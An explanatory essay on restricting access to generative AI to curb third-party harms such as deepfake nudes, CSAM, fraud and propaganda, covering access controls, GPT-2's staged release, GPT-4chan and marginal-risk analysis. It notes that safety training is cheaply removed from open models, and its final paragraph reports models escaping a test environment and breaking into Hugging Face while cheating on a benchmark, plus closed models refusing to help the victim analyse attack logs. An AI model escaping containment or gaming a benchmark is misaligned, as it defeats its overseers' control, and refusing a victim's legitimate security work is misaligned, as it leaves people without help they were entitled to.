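# Restricting access to AI to prevent large-scale harmful content, and what it costs users

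## Harmful content at scale and the ways a developer can restrict access

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video. Most people use them lawfully, to write, program, draw or pass the time. A few use them to make sexual pictures of a classmate, imitate a relative's voice to beg for money, or fill a comment thread with fake people. The person hurt is usually neither the user nor the developer, so this is called third-party harm. Restricting access would therefore mostly burden users who have done nothing wrong, often to protect people who have never used the system.

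Access control means any measure a developer uses to limit who can use an AI capability, how much they can use it, or for what purpose. People hold roughly four views on it. Some want developers to restrict capabilities that badly hurt third parties. Others want access open by default, with the law punishing abuse afterwards. Some distrust whoever would control access, whether a company or a state. Others want access to depend on how much is known about the user, with better-known users getting more.

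### When the harm happens

The kinds of content at issue do their damage at different moments, and the moment decides which remedies can work.

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) does harm as soon as someone makes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives it as the example of content that harms even when everyone knows AI generated it. Some of it also involves real children. In 2023, researchers found hundreds of abuse images in an open dataset that developers had used to train image models, including Stable Diffusion.

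Non-consensual intimate imagery consists of sexual images of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. In polls cited in the same review, people overwhelmingly regard even generating such images as deeply harmful, so in the public's view this harm also starts when the image is made. The harm then grows with every viewer and depends little on whether viewers believe the image is real. For example, pupils who pass round a fake nude of a girl in their year generally know that it is fake.

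Harassment does harm when the target sees it, except for defamation, which works only if other people believe it. Fraud depends wholly on belief. A cloned voice causes no loss until a parent or a finance officer believes it is real and sends money, and executives have authorised transfers of millions on that basis. Spam wastes people's attention when they see it and does more harm when they believe it. An influence operation is a campaign to sway opinion that hides who is behind it. It needs people to believe both the claim and that the crowd making it consists of ordinary people.

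Labels and detectors can help only when the harm depends on people believing the content, and even then they help modestly. In one experiment reported in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that participants identified correctly from 10.7% to 21.6%. Even a perfect label would not prevent the main harm of CSAM and intimate images. Fraud and influence operations are easier to stop after the content is made, because the perpetrator still needs a bank transfer or a set of convincing accounts, which a bank or a platform can block. The case for acting at the model itself is therefore strongest for sexual content.

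### Cost, skill and volume

People forged photographs and wrote propaganda long before generative AI, but the technology has made both cheaper and easier and lets one person produce more. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) is the closest thing the field has to a general theory of when to restrict access. It puts the price of 750 words from one of OpenAI's models at $0.002, or $2,000 for a million articles of that length. The price is from 2023, but it gives the order of magnitude.

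The skill needed to make harmful content has dropped fastest for images. A convincing fake once took hours in Photoshop, but schools now report pupils using "nudify" apps to turn ordinary photographs of classmates, mostly girls, into nudes. An early example of AI-generated text at volume came in 2019, when a Harvard student used a language model to submit 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Officials took them seriously until the student owned up. AI output has also become more convincing as its volume has grown. In one study, people who had chatted with a model for five minutes mistook its text for a human's 77% of the time, and in another, listeners accepted cloned voices as the real speaker in 80% of cases.

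Cheaper production matters less when production was not the main obstacle. An influence operation has to get its posts in front of people and change their minds, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites theoretical work and simulations in which distribution costs and the difficulty of persuasion limit the effect. A fake intimate image, by contrast, can do harm once a single recipient shares it in a group chat. Cheaper production therefore probably increases the number of people harmed by sexual fakes more than the number persuaded by propaganda.

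### Ten controls, and what survives a download

Most of what a developer can do depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the servers of the developer or a cloud company, and users send it requests through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). With an open-weights model, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers set in training that determine the model's behaviour, then modify the model and run it in private. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that such a release cannot be undone. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access between fully closed and fully open, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) explains that a developer loses the power to monitor, limit, revoke, patch or retire each downloaded copy. The table draws on the last two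 papers and lists controls roughly from weakest to strongest, though a strict filter can restrict users more than a lax identity check.

| Control | On a hosted model | Once the weights are open |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Lists forbidden uses and gives grounds for closing an account | A licence can carry the same terms, but the developer cannot see breaches |
| Refusals | Training leads the model to decline certain requests | Come with the download; further training can remove them |
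| Filters on requests and outputs | Separate software blocks a request or a result | Whoever runs the model can leave the filter off |
| Rate limits | Cap what one account can generate | Gone; only the user's hardware sets a cap |
| Payment or identity requirements | Make accounts costlier and tie them to a person | Can guard the download page, until one recipient passes on a copy |
| Monitoring and bans | Staff find patterns across requests and close accounts | Gone |
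| Withholding a feature | Leaves one capability out of the product | Works only if the model itself lacks the capability, and others may train it in |
| Staged release | Allows study of each step before the next | Delays later steps; no step is reversible |
| Hosting only | Keeps every control above available | Ends with a leak or a decision to publish |
| Not releasing | Denies the capability to all outsiders | Ends the same way |

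Usage policies don't prevent misuse by themselves. Meta's licence for its open-weights models prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues recount that the models were allegedly used in Chinese military work.

Refusals and filters can misjudge a request because its wording doesn't reveal its purpose. The same question about how to break into a network may come from an attacker or from someone hired to keep attackers out. Filters on image requests also block harmless requests and let harmful ones through. In early 2023, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 declined to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat, while indirect wording could still produce violent pictures. Anderljung and Hazell expected such filters to block many more innocent requests than harmful ones, but they wrote before several generations of better classifiers, so their forecast needs to be checked against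 newer data. Solaiman's objection is less dated. Somebody has to choose the forbidden categories, and blocking sensitive topics can stop a system from depicting whole groups of people.

Open weights pose a different problem because people can undo a model's safety training. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers did this to a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 in computing costs.

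Rate limits can reduce harms that depend on volume, such as spam, but not those that take only one output, such as a single image that humiliates a student. Identity requirements deter misuse by making users traceable, but they reduce privacy. Monitoring an account can reveal patterns that a filter on single outputs would miss, such as fifty near-identical letters that claim to be from a bank. Banning the account is less effective the easier it is to open another.

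Developers can switch off a feature in the product, as with the editing of photographs of real people that became the issue at Grok, xAI's chatbot. They can also try to keep the model from developing the capability. OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from DALL-E 2's training data, and the makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed sexual content from theirs. This is the only measure in the table with a real chance of still working after a model is downloaded, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the filtering of sexual training data an increasingly effective barrier to intimate fakes. Skilled people can still get round it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts the safeguards with distinct implications for open weights into five groups, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and treats all of them as unfinished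 research.

Even the strongest access controls can fail all at once if a model's weights leak. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022, planning to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Not releasing a model at all, as Google initially chose with its image generator Imagen, avoids misuse by outsiders but also prevents them from checking the system for faults.

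One developer's restrictions also do not bind other developers, so a blocked user can look for a substitute with much the same capability. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), open-weights models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year, and the gap had shrunk. That lag offers little protection against fake images, because an older model may be good enough to make them.

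### GPT-2 and the first staged release

The public argument over these choices began with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a prompt with a page or so of coherent prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse and fake content on social media, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code.

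OpenAI did not expect withholding the model to work for long. Its staff wrote that some other researchers could reproduce the result, and that withholding the model would limit who did so first and allow time for discussion. By May they were calling this approach staged release, which meant publishing a family of models gradually and examining the effects after each step. The version with 124 million parameters had come out in February; 355 million followed in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, four university partners studied misuse, detection and bias, some with early access to the larger versions under a legal agreement. In August OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million version, could still change the plan.

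Outsiders disagreed about whether OpenAI should have withheld the full GPT-2 model and about how it handled the decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the withholding because fake media had never been so easy to make. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but criticised how it had gone about it. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the plan for a gradual release but doubted "whether all the fanfare was warranted". A post on the fast.ai site, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), argued that the hard part in technology is usually showing that something can be done, which OpenAI had just done.

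*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of what happened next. The team sorted possible misusers into three tiers: people with little skill and few resources, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-backed teams. They then monitored public forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, which the team attributed mainly to the press coverage, but those people showed little understanding of the technology. By mid-May the discussion had died down, and nobody seemed to be writing code for spam or phishing.

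Tests by OpenAI's partners were more worrying. In a Cornell University survey, participants gave text from the full GPT-2 model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. OpenAI cited the small difference between the two largest models as one reason to release the full one. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on four kinds of extremist writing and got usable propaganda for each. OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the full model's output, which the company judged too low to rely on the detector alone.

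Meanwhile, two students at Brown University copied the model using about $50,000 of cloud computing and published their version in August. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also built a copy but decided, after talking to researchers, not to publish it. By then the marginal risk of OpenAI's release, the harm it would add beyond what people could already do with other tools, had fallen considerably. OpenAI published the full model on 5 November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

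That sentence is weak evidence that such fears are overblown, though people who think so like to cite it. GPT-2 needed several tries to produce a decent sample, so it was a poor tool for anyone. The monitoring covered public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues said they could not follow well-resourced groups. OpenAI also could not observe what people did with the weights once they had them.

OpenAI learned more from GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, which it kept on its own servers. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model. Many were doing things that nobody had considered a top risk, such as promoting dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had capped the length of outputs for fear of long misleading articles, but a pilot study showed that the caps had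 little effect on violations. Hosting a model also gives the developer evidence about misuse, which in this case showed that OpenAI had partly been guarding against the wrong thing.

Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to affect mainly misusers of low and middle sophistication, an expectation central to much of the later debate. Opportunistic misusers abuse a tool because it is at hand and would not work hard to find another, while sophisticated misusers have the skill, money or backing to find a substitute. How much a restriction achieves therefore depends on which group does most of the harm.

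### A way to weigh the two sides

The trade-off fits in one line. Let p be the share of users who are malicious, h the harm each of them does, s the share of that harm a restriction prevents, and c what the restriction costs each lawful user. Let K be a cost to society, counted per user, that falls on no one in particular, such as weaker outside scrutiny of AI systems when academics lose access. Then restriction pays if

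p × h × s > (1 − p) × c + K

Suppose one user in 100,000 is malicious, the restriction prevents half the harm, and K is zero. The left side is h × 0.000005 and the right side is almost c, so h must exceed about 200,000 times c. If a lawful user loses ten cents' worth of usefulness a year, each malicious user would have to do more than $20,000 of harm a year. A fraudster who cheats one company out of $1 million does far more harm than that, while someone who makes a single tasteless joke picture does far less.

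The threshold depends heavily on p. If one user in 1,000 is malicious, the same ten cents puts the threshold at only about $200 of harm. For an application like DeepNude, built to remove the clothes from people in photographs, p approaches one and lawful users have almost no effect on the threshold. K affects the threshold as much as c does. In the first example, each cent of K per user raises it by $2,000 per malicious user.

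Both c and s are easy to misread. The cost c is averaged over all lawful users, so a filter that wrongly blocks one in 1,000 of them, at a loss of $20 to that person, has a c of two cents. A precise filter can therefore pass the test when a less precise one fails. The share s is the share of harm prevented, not the share of malicious users stopped. If nine of ten malicious users do one unit of harm each and the tenth does 91, a control that stops only those nine has stopped 90% of the malicious users but prevented 9% of the harm.

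Anderljung and Hazell proposed a similar test, the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They multiply a value ratio (total harm from misuse over total value from use) by a targetedness ratio (how strongly the intervention affects misuse compared with use). If v is the value a lawful user gets, the value ratio is p × h divided by (1 − p) × v, and the targetedness ratio is s divided by c/v. The v cancels, and the product exceeds one exactly when the inequality above holds with K at zero. Anderljung and Hazell include wider losses to society, such as reduced academic scrutiny, in the value of use, while the per-user form counts them separately as K.

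Those who argue from rights reject weighing the harm prevented against the burden on users. On their view, a woman whose photograph someone has turned into pornography has a claim against that treatment which no amount of inconvenience to users could outweigh. The same reasoning can favour a lawful user, who has a claim not to lose a means of expression because a stranger might abuse it, however great the harm. Anderljung and Hazell do count lost freedom and privacy among the downsides of intervening, but someone who argues from rights would object that this treats rights as interests that a large enough benefit can outweigh.

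## The case for restricting access to protect third parties

Supporters of restricting access to protect third parties argue from four premises:

1. A few users do most of the harm, because a generator lets one person produce what used to take a team.
2. The victims agreed to nothing. They do not use the system, cannot opt out of it and mostly cannot protect themselves from it.
3. The developer can stop the harm more cheaply than anyone else, because every request passes through its servers.
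4. Punishment comes after the damage, and often nobody finds the culprit.

The developer should therefore restrict the capability, even though nearly everyone who loses it is innocent.

Anderljung and Hazell defend a more guarded version. They describe misuse as a chain in which someone obtains a capability and misuses it, the harm reaches a victim, and others respond. They generally prefer to act late in the chain, when more is known about what the person did. They favour restricting the capability itself when later measures are too weak, the possible harm is great and the restriction can be aimed at misuse. All three conditions vary with the type of content, so their version supports only some restrictions.

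### A billion users, ten thousand of them malicious

Suppose an AI service has a billion users and 10,000 of them, or one in 100,000, are malicious. If each uses it to produce 300 harmful items a day, together they produce three million a day, or about 1.1 billion a year. If they instead used a photo editor and spent two hours on each picture, they would produce about 40,000 in an eight-hour day.

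Even a large police operation that caught 1,000 of these people would leave the rest producing 2.7 million items a day. If the developer instead capped every account at 30 items a day, and offenders did not open extra accounts, output would fall to 300,000 without anyone having to identify them.

The cap also limits lawful users. Suppose 1% of them want more than 30 items a day and each loses $10 worth of usefulness a year. That is ten million people, or 1,000 for every malicious user. By the test in the previous section, the cap is justified if each malicious user does more than about $11,000 of harm a year, or roughly ten cents per item. A junk comment under a news story may do less harm than that, while a sexual picture of a real person does far more. The same cap could therefore be excessive for text but easy to justify for images.

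The figures are invented, and the example assumes that a few users cause most of the harm. It shows only that a tiny share of users could cause a very large problem.

### What victims and police can do

The claim about victims is strongest for children. The Internet Watch Foundation (2026), a British charity that works to remove CSAM from the internet, calls every AI-generated item a violation of "the most basic rights to safety, dignity, and childhood itself". A child cannot prevent this by being careful, since an ordinary school photograph is enough to create such an item.

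Adults can report a fake after it appears, but reporting may achieve little. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites a 2024 audit of the social network X. In three weeks, X removed none of the images the auditors reported as non-consensual nudity, but it quickly removed those they reported as copyright violations. A victim who did not own the copyright in the picture was left with the less effective kind of report.

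There is less evidence on punishment. Fontana and colleagues also cite a study of three forums where people make sexual fakes, which found that a new American regulation did not suppress the activity. People on such forums are committed and often anonymous, so they are the hardest to deter. A pupil who passes round a fake of a classmate is much easier to identify. Punishing that pupil may well deter others, but it does not undo the harm to the girl in the picture.

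### Structured access

How easily the developer can intervene depends on how people access the model. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) named the arrangement that supporters of restriction usually have in mind. The developer keeps the model and lets people use it through an interface that the developer controls. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building.

The case for restricting access starts from the fact that a model is both information, stored in a file that people can copy, and a tool. The owner of a set of facts can disclose some and keep the rest private, but partial disclosure works poorly for a tool with many uses, because people either know too little to use it at all or know enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without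 the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate any text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model.

Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model, for what and how much. Developers can build them into the model through training or into the procedure for getting access. For example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients can turn away customers who plan to use it for diagnosis, rather than remove medicine from the training data. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by retraining the model or building a copy. Shevlane thinks these controls are far easier to enforce when the model stays on the developer's servers.

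OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example of restricted access. The company allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive cases, such as writing social media posts, one by one. A developer that controls access can watch how customers use the model, limit how much they use it, update the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Being able to make these changes later matters because developers are bad at predicting misuse. OpenAI found that people misused GPT-3 in ways that few had expected.

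DNA synthesis is a close parallel. Some laboratories print DNA sequences to order, and they have to screen the orders because a customer could want a sequence for a biological weapon. Screening works as long as customers receive the DNA and not the printer. As the printers become more common, Shevlane notes, some people are calling for manufacturers to build locks into them. A developer that publishes a model's weights faces the same problem, because any safeguard then has to be built into the model.

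Structured access lets someone inspect what users do. Shevlane suggests that developers could monitor use while preserving privacy, but says this still needs work.

### Four steps made into one

Access also depends on where a developer puts the generator. According to Fontana and colleagues, making a sexual fake of a real person used to take four steps:

1. Get hold of a capable tool, such as a nudify app or a specially trained model.
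2. Find a picture of the target and upload it.
3. Generate the fake in private.
4. Post it somewhere else.

Each step took time, skill or nerve, and spreading the picture was separate from making it. Grok, which is built into X, removes most of these obstacles. A user can reply to a photograph someone has posted there and ask Grok to change it, and Grok's answer is a public post.

Small obstacles matter most for opportunistic misusers. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the people who are mildly tempted to publish a fake give up at each step. Cutting the process from four steps to one would then raise the share who publish from one in 16 to one in two, an eightfold increase, even though none of them has become more malicious.

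Making sexual images of real people had already become easy, however. OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026) summarises research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which found that YouTube and X had directed more than 5.7 million users to nudify apps between December 2025 and March 2026. Grok was therefore more distinctive for combining making the images with publishing them. That supports a narrow restriction, such as a check that blocks sexual edits of real people before they appear in public, more than it supports general limits on image generation. Fontana and colleagues recommend such a check.

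The argument is weaker for influence operations and fraud. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* describes groups that used ChatGPT as one part of a longer process, so removing the model would leave the rest of their operation in place.

### GPT-4chan

An episode from June 2022 shows how much control remains over a model when its weights are open. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a large YouTube audience, started with GPT-J, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) recounts how he trained it further on more than 130 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racism and extremism. The new model, GPT-4chan, wrote much as the board's users did. Kilcher then ran bots on the board without disclosing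 what they were. Andrey Kurenkov, writing in The Gradient (2022), reports that they posted over 30,000 times in a few days, including 15,000 times in one 24-hour period.

One person with a modified model flooded a forum, which fits the premise that a few users do most of the harm. The case also shows why culprits are hard to find. The board's users could tell from the volume of posts that a bot was posting, but Kilcher told The Verge that they had mostly wondered about "some person from the seychelles". The public learned who was responsible because Kilcher released a video about it.

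EleutherAI could not withdraw GPT-J from someone who already had a copy. Safety tests of GPT-J would also have shown little about GPT-4chan, a version that someone else made from it. Toh and Jain argue that an evaluation of an open model does not carry over to the versions other people make.

Hugging Face, the most widely used site for sharing models, had more options. Kilcher had uploaded GPT-4chan there, with a box where visitors could try it. In the thread *Decision to Post*, a user named KCramer asked why anyone would let such a bot post unfiltered. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, replied that the experiment was "pretty bad and inappropriate", but Hugging Face at first kept the model available for research, on condition that Kilcher added warnings and the trial box was switched off. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, proposed following the practice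 for sensitive medical data, where applicants register, describe their research and sign an agreement. Hugging Face rushed out a feature that put conditions on downloads, and soon blocked downloads of GPT-4chan altogether.

Posting as ykilcher in *Conditions for availability*, Kilcher then asked what terms would persuade the company to restore the model. Staff answered that the block was indefinite because they could find no licence or access gate that would limit the model to research. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times and put copies on other sites. The company could make the model harder for casual visitors to find and use, but it could not recall those copies.

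Kilcher challenged critics to name a concrete harm that GPT-4chan had caused and that older open models could not have, a question about marginal risk. Kurenkov replied that a model already trained to produce hate speech saves the next person much of the work. Anna Rogers, another researcher, compared the damage to passive smoking, which builds up without any single exposure a victim could identify. If Rogers is right, the lack of a documented victim proves little, but supporters of restriction also cannot measure what blocking access to the model achieved. Kilcher added that nobody else had received the bots' code and that 4chan had blocked the posting. A forum can therefore sometimes stop a flood of posts after the developer has lost control of the model.

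### Cameras, presses and photo editors

Anderljung and Hazell argue that realistic fakes used to take a long time to make and usually reached few people. AI generators now make them quickly, and people can share them widely through the internet and social media. This is their answer to critics who ask why AI companies should police their customers when camera makers do not, given that people have also used cameras for blackmail, printing presses for libel, and Photoshop for fake nudes.

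This is a difference of degree, and it is larger for sexual fakes than for propaganda, because propagandists could already write a false article in an afternoon without AI.

Society also restricts some tools in advance. Anderljung and Hazell point to drones, which manufacturers sell with virtual boundaries that make them stop and hover, and to internet providers that block or slow piracy sites. These examples show that such limits are familiar, but not that they are all wise. The printing press is an awkward example for both supporters and opponents of restriction, because England licensed printing until 1695 but used the licences largely against religious and political dissent.

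The comparison with cameras also fits some AI systems better than others. A developer that publishes a model's weights is like a camera maker, which doesn't see how its cameras are used after the sale. A company that hosts a model is more like a print shop, which receives each job and can turn it down. Asking the company to refuse certain requests is a smaller demand than asking a camera maker to control every photograph.

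### Requests that do not reveal their purpose

A second objection is that a developer cannot tell what a user intends. Anderljung and Hazell largely accept this for single requests. In spear phishing, a fraudster tailors a message to one person to trick them into revealing something valuable. The message can look just like a marketing email, so a filter strict enough to stop it would also obstruct marketing emails.

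Their answer is to monitor accounts over time and investigate or limit only users who keep producing suspicious messages. OpenAI (2025) described a scam network that had asked its model to remove long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. That request is innocent by itself and becomes informative only alongside the rest of the network's activity. It also shows that people who misuse AI adapt to whatever they think will give them away.

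Monitoring over time has two weaknesses. It misses people who offend once, and Fontana and colleagues found that repeat requesters accounted for only 56% of the confirmed sexual fakes in their sample from Grok. It also works best when the developer keeps its methods secret. Anderljung and Hazell compare this to speed cameras, which catch fewer drivers once everyone knows where they are. But when the methods are secret, a lawful user may lose access without learning which rule they broke.

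For sexual images of real people, intent matters much less. Making one without consent wrongs the person in it, whether the user meant it as revenge or as a joke. A request does not reliably show consent either, so Fontana and colleagues had to estimate it from whether users described the person in the picture as themselves or as someone else. A developer could decline all sexual edits of real people's photographs unless it had evidence of consent. Among lawful users, this would mainly affect adults who edit pictures of themselves or of willing partners.

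Enforcing even this rule takes more than a list of banned words. A request to change someone's clothes may be harmless in a fashion mock-up but abusive with a stranger's photograph. Fontana and colleagues therefore want safeguards to examine the whole conversation, including the source picture and the result.

### Responsibility for what customers do

Supporters can accept the critics' further claim that a developer is no more to blame for a customer's crime than a shop that sold the burglar a crowbar, because a duty to prevent harm does not require guilt. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of American credit-card law, which lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50. This gives the bank a reason to invest in security, even though it did not steal the card. Shevlane points out that shops likewise have to refuse to sell alcohol to children.

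These duties have limits, and a duty on AI developers would need limits too. Gorwa and Veale distinguish three grounds on which a site that hosts models might act: the maker's intended use, misuse that has occurred, and uses that the model's capabilities make likely. They compare these to intent, knowledge and strict liability in law. Intended use is enough to condemn an application like DeepNude. But a general image generator has many good uses, and a duty based only on what a model could do would cover almost every capable model.

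A company's knowledge is a more workable basis for holding it responsible. Once it learns that its generator regularly produces sexual fakes of real people, it can no longer treat each one as a stranger's unforeseeable act. The crowbar comparison is even weaker for Grok, because the company's own system makes the picture and posts it.

Even when an AI developer can prevent a harm, someone else can sometimes do it more easily. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if firms had not invested in anti-spam technology. Email providers can filter spam on arrival without knowing who wrote it or what software they used. A sexual deepfake does much of its harm before any such filter could act, so the company running the generator is usually the one that has to prevent it.

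## The case for broad access and for punishing misuse instead

People who want AI access to be open by default would rely on the law and on defences such as spam filters and bank checks, rather than on limits set by the developer.

Supporters of broad access point out that a general-purpose model is useful to nearly everyone who has it, often in ways its developer could not have predicted. The harm comes from particular acts, such as fraud, many of which were crimes long before generative AI. Penalties for those acts burden only the people who commit them, not every user, as a restriction on the model would. Anyone who proposes a restriction should therefore have to show that the model adds harm and that no less burdensome measure would prevent it.

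AI Frontiers' commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) turns this into a rule for regulators: permit powerful open-weights models by default, and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. The commentary accepts limits on tools designed for unlawful use, which would cover an app like DeepNude, and would let governments require outside testing before a release. It objects to withholding a general tool because of harms that experts merely suspect. Most of its examples are catastrophic harms, such as cyberattacks and engineered pandemics, for which it found the evidence thin. The evidence on sexual fakes is much stronger, so the same rule could justify restrictions to prevent them.

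### Marginal risk in six steps

Finding evidence of added harm means measuring marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) supplied the method that most later work starts from. It counts only deliberate misuse and compares open models with closed ones or with older technologies, such as web search. For example, a language model that gives accurate facts about a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

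Their method has six steps, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security:

1. **Identify the threat.** Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and what skill and money that person has.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Establish how much of this harm people already do without open models.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** These may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as a ban on distributing CSAM.
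4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Ask what open models add once the existing defences have done their work. The comparison can also be with a hypothetical, such as the same model on the developer's servers. In that case the analyst has to count the ways people get round a hosted model's safeguards.
5. **Ask how easily defences could adapt.** Defenders can change their methods too, sometimes with the help of the same models.
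6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** A forecast of falling costs, for instance, can decide the result.

Kapoor and colleagues scored seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and judged six of them incomplete. They gave four no credit for evidence of marginal risk. The complete one, a 2023 study of computer-generated CSAM, found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the CSAM on the forums it covered, but that most of these images came from Stable Diffusion models, whose watermarks people had disabled. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. But such a study can't show by itself that open models have increased the risk.

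The method covers only part of a release decision, because it provides no way to weigh added harm against benefits or to address unforeseen misuses, such as those OpenAI encountered with GPT-3.

### Propaganda and intimate images compared

Kapoor and colleagues themselves applied the method to intimate images. They also criticised a 2023 study of how much money language models save propagandists, and the middle column below draws on those criticisms.

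| Step | AI-written propaganda | Non-consensual intimate imagery |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Propagandists write posts cheaply for influence operations | Individuals and online groups make sexual images of people they know or of public figures |
| Existing risk | State agencies already produced posts in volume; how many minds they changed is unclear | People used Photoshop, then face-swapping; users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
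| Existing defences | Social networks already try to counter influence operations | Platforms can take down known images together, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| What open models add | Cheaper text, with no evidence that it reaches or sways more people | Non-experts can make images of a specific person, and there are documented victims |
| Room for new defences | Platforms can act on how accounts behave, whoever wrote the posts | Nobody can recall the models; sites can remove specially trained versions and the images |
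| Main uncertainty | Whether writing was ever the expensive part | Whether offenders simply move to encrypted or anonymous channels |
| Result | Marginal risk not shown | Considerable marginal risk |

The answers differ because an image generator supplies a skill that most would-be offenders lacked, while propagandists could already write.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* that they found very little evidence that open language models help bad actors more than closed ones do, but significant added risk from open image and voice generators. When people used a Microsoft image tool to make nude pictures of Taylor Swift, the company quickly fixed the tool. No one can fix an open model this way, because users can remove the fix.

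Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting the release of image models, because these have become so cheap to train and run that governments could not police everyone able to do it. They think a crackdown on the platforms that distribute the images is easier to justify and enforce. This argument about feasibility is persuasive for models that people have already downloaded, but much less so for a hosted generator, whose developer can act within days of learning about a problem, as the Microsoft case shows.

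### An audience is harder to make than a post

The bottleneck argument applies beyond propaganda. If a harmful activity has several stages, making one easier helps the perpetrator only as much as that stage was holding them back. An influence operation needs text, but it also needs accounts that look real, followers, and ways to avoid the platform's moderators. Kapoor and colleagues think this distribution work is likely to cost more than the writing.

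Suppose a propagandist spends $1 writing each post and $9 distributing it. If writing became free, the same budget would buy 11% more posts. If writing had cost $9 and distribution $1, the budget would buy ten times as many. These invented figures show why the price of text alone is a poor guide to how much propaganda people see.

If distribution is the bottleneck, the people who control distribution are in the best position to act. A social network can see that 200 accounts opened on the same day and praise the same politician every morning. The company whose model wrote the posts may see only 200 ordinary requests for political comment. A network's defences also work against posts from any model, and against posts that people wrote themselves. The same is true of spam filters and of banks' defences against fraud.

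This argument has two weak points. AI may also make distribution easier, for instance by running fake accounts or rewording each post so that no two match. And a company that could easily act may choose not to, as when X left up intimate images that had been reported. The argument also fails for those images because they can do harm without a large audience, for example when shared in a class group chat.

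### What people do with a model they control

Open weights give users fairly concrete benefits that restriction would take away. The clearest is privacy, because someone who runs a model on their own machine does not have to send a patient's records or a client's accounts to another company. A hosted provider can promise confidentiality, but the user has to trust the promise. Local models also work without an internet connection. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* makes a related argument about activists under authoritarian rule.

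Open weights also let people adapt a model to work its developer had no commercial reason to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking as examples. Starting from a finished model saves people the cost of training one, which Kapoor and colleagues estimated at around $6 million for the Llama 2 models at early-2024 cloud prices. By August 2025, according to AI Frontiers, developers had shared over 140,000 models derived from Meta's Llama family and 160,000 from Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

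Researchers need a model's weights to study how it works internally, and they need a fixed copy to repeat an experiment, because companies regularly retire hosted models. Access to weights also lets outside auditors check a developer's claims. Safeguards can obstruct legitimate research. Kapoor and colleagues cite a project that simulated human behavior, including toxic speech that most closed models would have suppressed. But attackers can also use an open model to look for weaknesses in similar closed ones.

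A case from July 2026 shows the value of not depending on one supplier. Some OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds. A safeguard against hackers had hindered the victim of an attack, so the company instead used open models that it could run itself.

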